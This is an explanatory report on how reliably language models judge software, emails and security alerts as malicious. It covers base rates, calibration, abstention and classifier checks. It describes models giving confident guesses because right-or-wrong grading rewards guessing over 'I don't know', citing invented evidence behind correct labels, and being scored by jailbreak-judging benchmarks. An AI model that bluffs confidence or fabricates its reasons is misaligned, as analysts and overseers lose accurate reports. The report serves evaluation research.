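# How reliable language models are at judging malicious content, and how trained classifiers can check them

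## What is a malicious-content verdict, and how is its reliability measured?

Large language models are general-purpose systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and answer questions in writing. Since about 2023, security companies have used them to judge whether a piece of software, an email or a warning from a monitoring system is malicious, meaning that somebody made or sent it to do harm. The model's answer is called a verdict. Some systems act on verdicts before a person looks at them, so it matters how often they are wrong and whether a second stage can catch the errors. That stage could be a trained classifier, a smaller statistical model that learns from examples people have already labelled malicious or benign.

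### From item to action

What the model receives depends on the content. For a software package, a bundle of code that developers download from a public registry, the model reads the source files. Compiled programs are harder because their machine code can be longer than the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, handles this. Its software extracts the program's entry points, the system functions it calls, its readable strings and summaries of selected functions, and gives the model only that digest. A security alert is much shorter, often a single record from a detection rule that matched something odd, and may not contain enough information for a verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues,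 2026) describes a test environment in which the model starts from one alert and has to search the surrounding logs for whatever else it needs.

The simplest verdict is a label, malicious or benign, usually with a written reason. VirusTotal (2026) added a scanner for software extensions that labels each one benign, suspicious or malicious and assigns a risk level. The alert system in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) can also return "uncertain", or request more evidence and repeat the investigation. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) have the model give a number for how malicious a file is, along with its confidence in that rating. They then use a cut-off of 0.5 to convert the number into a label.

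Microsoft documents an agent that acts on its own verdicts about security alerts, including emails that employees have reported as phishing. It resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges the threat real. A wrongly closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, and the attack continues, while a wrongly escalated one takes up an analyst's time.

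Time wasted on false positives can lead people to abandon a detection system. PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). PyPI's maintainers suggested a limit of 20 minutes a week for reviewing false positives. The paper's detector raises 2.18 a day, which leaves about 80 seconds to review each one.

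### Wrong labels, invented evidence and missing answers

A verdict can carry the wrong label even when every statement in its explanation is true. On 18 October 2025 VirusTotal ran its model over 9,981 Apple program files that it had never seen before, and the model flagged 164. One was a component of Hopper, a tool for taking programs apart. The model accurately described the component's behaviour, including a persistent communication channel and a set of command handlers, but called it malicious. Quintero and colleagues found that it was a legitimate server.

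A model can also give the right label but make up the evidence. This is a form of hallucination, a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or that the input does not support. The best measurements come from a related task, finding accidental flaws in code. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the cause that each of ten models named with the cause that experts had verified, and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. In their lead example, the model correctly labelled a function vulnerable but described the faulty line as good practice and attributed the flaw to a harmless line, so a developer who trusted the report would have repaired the wrong one.

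Estimates of how common this is vary widely. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports fabricated or uncheckable claims in about 60% of correct verdicts, but its counts for individual models are hard to reconcile with that figure. Three of the four models almost never cited outside knowledge, and 19 to 28% of those models' answers relied on unverifiable assumptions. Only the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, could reach 60%, and only if none of its answers had both kinds of fault. By contrast, *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs, found that 94% of correct detections named the real defect.

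*Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared models' audits of Android apps with reports by human analysts. In more than 58% of the errors, the models failed to find the decisive evidence or to connect scattered pieces of it into one attack. These errors matter even when the label is right, because analysts need the explanation to work out what the malware did and what to clean up.

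Finally, a tool may give no usable answer. In one experiment, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, generated 73,150 responses and could parse only 50,892. Timeouts, formatting problems and execution errors accounted for the other 30%. File size can also be a problem: Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that existing scanners could analyse only 69.1 to 85.7% of 512 large files from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Attackers can make files too large on purpose. In June 2026, a compromised package called ai-sdk-ollama carried its payload as a list of 1.3 million numbers, in a file far too large for many models.

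A study's reported miss rate depends on how it counts unscanned files. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues treat them as benign, since a registry cannot have a person review every such file, and on that basis the scanners missed 28 to 40% of the malicious files. Excluding the unscanned files would give a lower miss rate for the same model.

### The two-by-two table

Most measures of reliability are calculated from a small table that compares verdicts with the truth. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI holds 73 benign packages for every malicious one, though their own inputs give a ratio closer to 71. At 73 to 1, a sample with 100 malicious packages has 7,300 benign ones. In this example, a hypothetical model flags 95% of the malicious packages and 10% of the benign ones.

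| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 95 | 730 | 825 |
| Model passes it | 5 | 6,570 | 6,575 |
| Total | 100 | 7,300 | 7,400 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the model flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the model flags, here 730 of 7,300, or 10%. Each rate uses counts from only one column, so neither changes if malicious packages become rarer.

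Precision is the share of flagged items, shown in the top row, that are malicious. Here it is 95 of 825, or 11.5%, so nearly nine in ten alarms are false even though the model catches 95% of the malware. Because precision combines counts from both columns, it depends on the base rate, which is the share of all incoming items that are malicious. Here the base rate is 100 in 7,400, or 1.35%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when few packages are malicious. The model gets 6,665 of 7,400 packages right, which is 90.1%. A program that always answered "benign" would get 7,300 right, or 98.6%, but would miss all 100 malicious packages.

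### Why the base rate dominates

Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is close to f, and the first is at most b. So most alarms will be false unless the false positive rate is below the base rate, however high the recall. In the running example, increasing recall from 95% to 100% raises precision only from 11.5% to 12.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% instead raises it to 56.5%.

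Stefan Axelsson brought this argument to computer security in a 1999 conference paper, followed by a journal version in 2000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and in Axelsson's view nobody would care when the alarm went off.

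The same formula gives the precision of a model with 95% recall in other settings:

| Base rate | 10% false positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 1.35% (running example) | 11.5% | 56.5% | 92.9% |
| 0.002% (Axelsson's network) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Precision measured on equal numbers of malicious and benign items can be far higher than precision in use. In the first column, a model's precision falls from 90.5% in the laboratory to 11.5% in the registry with no change in its behaviour. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

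Two of the inputs are uncertain. Nobody knows the true base rate in a package registry. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) assumes 10% and notes that other researchers have assumed 1%. The false positive rate of 10% is also high for a good current model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured rates between 0 and 1.2% on their large npm files, but they also counted files that a model could not scan as benign, which makes the rate look lower. The test had only 346 benign files, so a model with no false alarms could still have a true false positive rate of nearly 0.9%, which would mean more than 60 false alarms across 7,300 benign packages.

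### Measures for scores and confidence

When a model gives a probability as well as a label, its calibration can also be measured. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it gives 90% confidence. In *RTLReviewBench*, models that answered in under 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) reported near-certainty but were wrong a sixth to a third of the time. One of them, Gemma 4, gave full confidence on 224 of 228 designs. Models that reasoned at length were well calibrated.

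AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks malicious items above benign ones. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from strictest to loosest. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before choosing a cut-off, but it does not account for the base rate. Arp and colleagues give an example with one malicious item per hundred benign ones, in which the curve looks excellent but the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

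A system may also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of items it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes both by setting a confidence threshold, then counting the items at or above it and the errors among them. In the running example, the model makes 735 errors (5 missed packages and 730 false alarms), so its selective risk at full coverage is 9.9%. If it declined to answer on the 1,000 packages it was least sure of, and 500 of the errors were among them, coverage would fall to 86.5% and selective risk to 3.7%.

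*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a silent failure, which is an error in an answer that the system let through. This is the right risk to worry about, but measuring it has the same weakness as measuring accuracy. The program that always answers "benign" has full coverage and a selective risk of only 1.35%, even though it misses every malicious item. Coverage and selective risk therefore need to be reported with recall.

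### Before the model or after it

A cascade is a series of stages, each of which determines what the next one receives or whether an earlier answer stands. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the foundational work to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 used a cascade to speed up the detection of objects in images. Their first layer needed little computation and rejected most of the negatives, so the heavier computation was used only on the ambiguous remainder.

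A trained classifier placed before the language model does the same job. It checks all 7,400 packages at little cost, clears the plainly harmless ones and sends the rest to the model, so the operator pays for far fewer model calls. But if it clears a malicious package by mistake, the model never checks that package. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system for spotting attacks and faults in water networks, has a fast screen in this position, though its screen needs no training. The screen can only clear cases as harmless, and in the version that ends with a language model, it can do so only when a second method gives the same result. All other cases go to the model.

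A classifier can check the model's verdicts. The model still has to judge every package first. The classifier then accepts the verdict, overturns it, or defers by passing the package to a stronger model or a person. If it checks only the 825 flagged packages, it can remove false alarms but cannot recover the 5 malicious packages that the model passed. To find those, it would also have to check the other 6,575. The advantage of checking only flagged packages is that malicious ones are much more common among them. The classifier's base rate is then the model's precision, 11.5%, compared with 1.35% for the whole stream.

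A classifier's check adds less when its errors are correlated with the language model's, meaning that both tend to misjudge the same items. For example, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report that a long block of encoded code was enough on its own for a language model to call the harmless npm package @kittycad/lib malicious. A classifier that had learned to treat encoded blocks as a sign of malware would make the same mistake.

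## Why do language models err on vague or complex tasks?

A language model may misjudge a package because the request is vague or complex. A request is vague if nobody has said what counts as malicious, so two careful analysts could disagree and both be right. It is complex if there is one right answer but the evidence for it is long, hidden or scattered over many files. Clearer instructions help much more with vagueness than with complexity. In either case the model could answer "I don't know", but it often gives a confident verdict.

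The fullest theory of why models guess comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The four researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They trace errors to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to be more useful and accurate, and measure progress with tests.

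### Why imitation produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which imitates its training text well will still write false statements, even if every statement in that text is true. The proof compares writing with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which the model labels statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A pretrained model can do this task without further training, because it gives every string a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cut-off.

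A model that does badly at this task must also write errors, at a rate of at least:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid questions that it gets wrong when the cut-off is 1/|E|.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors, so the ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right.
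- δ (delta) is the gap between the share of the model's output that scores above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday. One date is valid and the other 364 are plausible errors, and the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error and is wrong only about the true one. True statements make up half of the questions, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date scores above the cut-off, so δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

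The factor of 2 comes from the even mix of true and false statements. A false statement above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) as a question, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. True statements below the cut-off are handled through the total probability of that region, which is the same in the model's output as in the training text to within δ. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there, and the rest goes to errors.

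Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its fit to the text, which is what pretraining optimizes. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after post-training.

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the theory estimates a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. This builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many things have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a pretrained model should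 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem lowers this minimum by a correction for sample size, which is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.

Security reports contain many facts like this. For example, one company's report may be the only source for which group registered a domain or which malware family a file belongs to. A model that adds such details to its explanation is at high risk of inventing them, even when its label is right. Nobody appears to have measured the singleton rate for security facts, so the size of the risk is unknown.

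### What changes when there are only two labels

The label itself is a different case, because programs that steal passwords share features that a model can learn. The general bound is also useless here. With one right label and one wrong one, |V|/|E| equals 1, and err_iiv cannot go much above 1/2, so the bound is about zero.

Theorem 3 in the preprint, which became Theorem 4 in *Nature*, covers questions with C possible answers, exactly one of them right, and no option to say "I don't know":

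err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

For two labels, C is 2 and the factor in front is 1, so the bound becomes err ≥ opt(G). G is the set of all classifiers that this type of model can form, with any parameter values and any cut-off. Each Is-It-Valid question now pairs a package with a proposed verdict that is correct half of the time, and opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any classifier in G achieves on those questions.

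To see why, suppose the model gives the right verdict on a package with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The same model can check a proposed verdict by accepting it if its probability is above a cut-off picked at random between 0 and 1. It accepts the wrong verdict when the cut-off is below 0.2 and rejects the right one when the cut-off is 0.8 or higher, each of which happens 20% of the time. Averaged over cut-offs, its error rate as a checker therefore equals its error rate as a judge. At least one cut-off does as well as the average, and the best classifier in G does at least as well as that cut-off, so err cannot be lower than opt(G).

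Giving a correct verdict is at least as hard as recognising one. If no model of a given type can tell right verdicts from wrong ones for some class of packages, no such model will judge those packages reliably. This bound has no δ term, so poor calibration does not exempt a model from it. Abstaining would let the model avoid an error on a package it cannot judge, but a system that accepts only "malicious" or "benign" rules that out.

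The bound covers only the share of all verdicts that are wrong. In the running example, a model that always answers "benign" gets just 1.35% of verdicts wrong, although it catches no malware. If G includes that model, opt(G) is at most 1.35%, and the minimum error rate that the theorem guarantees is no higher. We can therefore infer almost nothing about recall in a package registry from the theorem.

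It also covers only classifiers built from the language model's own probabilities. A classifier that uses other information, such as the age of the publisher's account, is outside G, and its error rate may be lower than opt(G). The checking stage that later sections examine may therefore reduce errors.

### Poor models, hard problems and unfamiliar inputs

Kalai and colleagues list several reasons why err_iiv or opt(G) may be high. One is that the model is the wrong kind for the task. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence with "He", the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart and must be wrong at least half of the time.

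A modern model has the same problem when software gives it only part of a file. If that part is identical for a malicious program and a harmless one, the model will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. If the two programs are equally common, it will be wrong 50% of the time on them, however capable it is.

A better model sometimes solves the problem. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. The model processes text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

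No model can reliably solve computationally hard problems, such as breaking a secure cipher. If a calibrated model that cannot break the cipher is asked for a decryption and gives one, it will almost always be wrong. The paper's lower bound on its error rate is 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ, where |M| is the number of possible messages and β measures how much better than chance the model recognises correct decryptions, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. Some malware downloads an encrypted payload and gets the key from the attacker's server when it runs. A model that has only the encrypted file cannot work out what the payload does, so any description it gives would be a guess. It may still have good reason to flag the package, since few legitimate packages hide code in this way.

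Another cause is distribution shift, which means that the inputs a model sees in use differ from those in its training. Malware is especially prone to this because attackers deliberately change their methods, so a model's training text describes older malware better than current malware. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, which may include reports that wrongly describe a harmless package as malicious.

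### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. According to Kalai and colleagues, it does so less than it should because the tests developers care about give no credit for that answer. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a package being malicious. Its expected score is 0.6 if it answers "malicious" and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. So a model that always guesses when unsure will score higher on a leaderboard than an otherwise identical model that says it is unsure.

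The researchers checked ten popular tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models fix real software bugs. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' requests, and "I don't know" may score lower on its scale than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and put the penalty in the question. The instructions name a confidence level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability q, its expected score for answering is

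q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

| Confidence level t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
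| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. The paper adds that the instructions should state t, and that the widely used tests should adopt this practice, since a few specialised hallucination tests will not outweigh all the others. If t is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains can each be best under a different penalty. If t is stated, one model can be best at every value of t by adjusting how often it abstains.

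An operator could put the same sentence in a request for a verdict. But it would treat all mistakes alike, and a missed piece of malware usually does more harm than a false alarm. It would also work only if the model can estimate its confidence accurately, which a later section covers. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would follow such an instruction well.

The paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that fit their training text well, although others have concluded from results like these that it is inevitable in general. A simple system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that models can abstain when uncertain, although accuracy will never reach 100%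 because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. This is correct, but the database system avoids hallucination by refusing nearly every question, and a malware scanner that did the same would leave nearly all the work to its analysts.

### What happens when a question leaves something out

The theory does not cover errors that arise from vague questions, because it defines errors using only the words of the question. The paper gives the example of someone who asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The answer is wrong for that person, but the theory does not count it as an error because nothing in the question rules it out. Evidence on vague questions therefore has to come from experiments.

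In November 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues reported the cleanest comparison so far in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each question came in a complete version and an underspecified version, which left out something needed to fix the right answer. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both versions had the same answer key, so the comparison does not depend on some questions being harder than others.

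| | Complete question | Underspecified question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| No answer, or a request for clarification | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 31.7% to 35.9% of the underspecified questions. When they did answer, all five were wrong more often than on the complete questions. Error rates rose most for Gemma 3, from 41.7% to 60.0%, and least for Nemotron 3 Super, from 40.7% to 43.5%.

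The share of all questions that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly when the questions were underspecified, because the models asked for clarification on many that they would otherwise have answered, rightly or wrongly. The stronger evidence that underspecification does harm comes from the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of them, the model was right on the complete version and wrong on the underspecified one, while the reverse happened in only 20.

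The wording of the answers gave little sign of whether they were wrong. About three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers to underspecified questions had a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using hedging to rank answers by how likely they were to be wrong gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than random guessing. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to underspecified questions included the assumption they rested on or a note that something was missing. An analyst therefore cannot rely on the tone of a model's verdict to show that the model filled in missing information.

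The exact figures warrant caution. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and none was a leading commercial model. Fourteen questions referred to answer options the models never saw, though the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when those questions were excluded. The two scorers had also counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team later relabelled 247 responses. The results fit the theory that models guess because grading rewards it, but Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test that cause.

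A much larger study, *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The researchers used a language model to mark 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets for 17 features of wording. They reworded each query six times, gave the versions to GPT-4o, and sorted the queries into three risk groups by how many of the six answers contained a hallucination: none, one to three, or four to six. Compared with other queries, those that lacked specific detail had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier group, and those with a clear, findable answer had about a third of the odds.

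This is a correlation from one model released in 2024, and vague queries may differ from precise ones in other ways. Still, it suggests that the effect in the smaller experiment is not limited to its 142 questions. Some features that make sentences hard for people, such as rare words and superlatives, had little or no link to hallucination, so a question that is easy for a person to read may still lead a model to hallucinate.

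*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. It studied research agents, language models that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. The researchers took requests from three collections of research questions and removed the scope (such as a period or country), the technical terms, or the user's preferences about the answer. The reports then covered much less of what the user had wanted, especially when scope or technical terms were missing. But the share of citations that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly. With all three removed, it rose by 0.45 percentage points for one agent and fell by 2.14 for another. The researchers conclude that vague requests do not cause more hallucination.

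The two findings are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Sadi and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it did not match what the question was meant to ask. Wen and colleagues checked whether each cited source supported its claim, and an agent can cite good sources for a report on the wrong question. Their measure also leaves out claims that had no citation. In both studies, the models mostly supplied the missing details themselves. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. The researchers suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large.

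Similarly, a model that has to guess what "malicious" means may describe a program accurately and cite real lines of its code, but still choose a label that the model's operator would reject.

### What the word "malicious" leaves open

Most requests for a verdict use the word "malicious" without defining it. The word usually implies an intent to do harm, which is often not evident from the file.

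Dual-use tools are the clearest case. A program that recovers forgotten passwords works the same way for a laptop's owner and for a thief, and a program that controls a computer remotely is useful to both a support desk and a spy. The difference is whether the computer's owner agreed to its use, and Kalai and colleagues' theory leaves out this kind of hidden context. For example, VirusTotal's model accurately described Hopper's server component but wrongly flagged it.

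Some software is unwanted but legal. For example, a browser extension may change the user's home page and report their browsing habits to an advertiser, after the user has clicked through an agreement that mentions both. Many companies would want a scanner to flag this extension, though its publisher would call it a legitimate product. A scanner can give such software a middle label, such as VirusTotal's "suspicious", but somebody still has to decide where to draw the lines between "suspicious" and the labels on either side.

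Researchers may disagree even about the labels used to test models. If 8 of 70 antivirus programs flag a file, a researcher who requires 5 detections will label it malicious, but one who requires 10 will not. Only the second researcher would count it as an error if a model classified the file as malicious.

These choices can change the measured results more than the choice of model does. In the running example of 7,400 packages, a model with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 95 malicious packages and 73 benign ones, for a precision of 56.5%. Suppose that all 73 collect users' data without clear consent, and that none of the other benign packages do. If the registry's rules count such packages as malicious, the same verdicts have 100% precision and 97.1% recall.

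### Writing the criteria down

The best evidence that written criteria help comes from a related task, judging whether a jailbreak worked. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and "worked" is as open to interpretation as "malicious". *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides separate criteria for each of 200 harmful requests. The criteria list specific things that a useful answer would have to name and steps that it would have to explain, with an average of 4.3 points per request. The judge checks whether the response contains each point instead of deciding whether it is harmful overall.

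Three different models then scored the same responses. With the written criteria, the variance between their scores was 0.0077. With three earlier scoring systems that used general instructions, it was between 0.043 and 0.045, so the criteria removed about 82% of the disagreement. (The paper's own range, 76 to 88%, includes comparisons with parts of one rival's score.)

Written criteria also made the judges less likely to count unhelpful responses as successful jailbreaks. The researchers collected responses that seemed helpful but mostly gave an attacker nothing useful. In some, the model had misunderstood the request and explained, for example, how to dismantle a bomb instead of how to build one. Judges with general instructions counted between 12% and 39% of these misunderstandings as successful jailbreaks, while judges with written criteria counted 7%. For responses that only reworded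 the request, the share fell from as much as 64% to 5%.

Two things limit how far this applies to malware. Huang and colleagues removed requests whose answers would be just as useful for an innocent purpose, so the test leaves out the dual-use cases that cause the most trouble for a scanner. They could also write criteria for each request in advance, whereas a registry has to judge new packages and can write criteria only for types of behaviour. Judges who agree may also be applying the same wrong rule. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, two people scored answers consistently but both misclassified requests for clarification, so someone still has to check the criteria against cases with a known answer.

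Taken together, the studies suggest that a well-defined task needs four parts. The wording below is an illustration for a package registry.

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| A definition | A package is malicious if it takes data, runs outside code or damages files in a way that its documentation does not disclose. |
| Borderline cases | Security-testing tools that describe themselves as such are benign. Packages that send usage data without mentioning it are malicious. |
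| A rule of evidence | Name the file and the lines that perform the action. Encoded or compressed code is not enough by itself. |
| An option to abstain | If you are less than 90% sure, answer "cannot tell" and state what is missing. |

Because the model cannot see intent, the definition relies on behaviour and disclosure, which the model can look for. The list of borderline cases records decisions that the operator would otherwise leave to the model, which might decide differently each time. The rule of evidence gives a person or a second program something to check. The last part lets the model abstain, which a two-label format does not allow. Asking what is missing makes the abstention useful, because the model can then request, for instance, the contents of a file that the package downloads.

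None of these studies tested malware verdicts, so it is unclear how much such wording would improve them. Publishing the rules could also help attackers write packages that barely comply, for example by disclosing data collection in a file that nobody opens.

### Why complex tasks are a separate problem

Even with a precise definition, a large package is just as hard to read. A complex task has a right answer, and the input contains the evidence needed to find it, but the model has to locate that evidence and combine it correctly.

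The effect of a query's length depends on the type of question. Across all the queries that Watson and colleagues studied, longer ones were associated with slightly less hallucination, probably because they contained more useful context. Among open-ended questions, however, risk rose with length. Queries with deeply nested clauses had 1.8 times the odds of falling into a riskier group, while queries with more clauses tended to have lower risk. All of these queries were of ordinary length, whereas a package may run to thousands of lines. The next section gives direct measurements for inputs of that size. When an input is too long for the model to take in, the problem is missing information, as it is for the trigram model, rather than difficulty.

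A task with many steps gives errors more chances to occur. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 20-step investigation correctly only 67% of the time if any mistake spoils the result. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices one, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Writing out intermediate steps can help, as the letter-counting example shows, because it turns one hard judgement into several easy ones, but it does not help if the steps stray from the question. When Wen and colleagues made requests vaguer, the research agents found more new documents but made no more use of them in later searches, and more of their search terms came from the models' memory.

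When evidence is spread across several places, a model also has to find all of it. One file in a package may read a password, a second may encode it, and a third may send it to an outside address. Each could be harmless alone. If a model spots each piece 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will spot all three only 73% of the time. This is consistent with the audits of Android apps by Zheng and colleagues, where more than half of the errors came from evidence that the models did not find or connect.

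Even a model that has all the facts may weigh them badly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 500 everyday questions with a similar trap and tested models from four companies. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a second test, with 2,925 questions, models had to choose between two similar scientists when one decisive fact ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so missing knowledge did not cause them.

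The paper explains this with a theorem that if a misleading cue was much more common in pretraining than the decisive one, the model will give the misleading answer a higher probability. However, the theorem assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the relative influence of the two cues, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence, and they show that a conspicuous detail can outweigh a decisive one.

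Malware analysis involves many such details. Malicious packages often contain a long block of encoded text, for example, and one such block was enough for a model to classify the harmless @kittycad/lib as malicious. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on code, so we don't know whether frequency in the training text caused this error. It would be easy to test by adding a conspicuous but innocent feature to harmless packages and counting how many verdicts change.

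## How reliable are verdicts on software?

In published tests on software, some systems caught nearly all the malware and one missed three quarters of it. The systems differ, but much of the variation comes from which files the researchers chose to test.

### Thirteen models on Python packages

Ryan and colleagues asked 13 models whether files from PyPI packages were malicious. Twelve were open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers tried five styles of prompt and up to three temperatures (a setting for how much randomness enters the answers). They scored each combination by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). F1 is 1 only if both are perfect, and a low value of either lowers it.

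Average F1 ranged from 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. The second-best model, Llama 3.3, averaged only 0.70. The low scores came mostly from false alarms. Precision was below 50% in 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, while recall was below 50% in only 1.6% of them.

A model's score means little without the exact settings, because results varied greatly with the prompt and temperature. A plain request gave an average F1 of 0.74, and adding worked examples cut it to 0.23. With examples, several models did no better than a program that called every file malicious, which would score 0.18 on this sample (the paper gives 0.14). Gemma 4 31B made no mistakes with the plain request but scored 0.15 when asked to explore several lines of reasoning. With one prompt, Qwen 3 Coder scored 0 at the lowest temperature and 1 at the highest.

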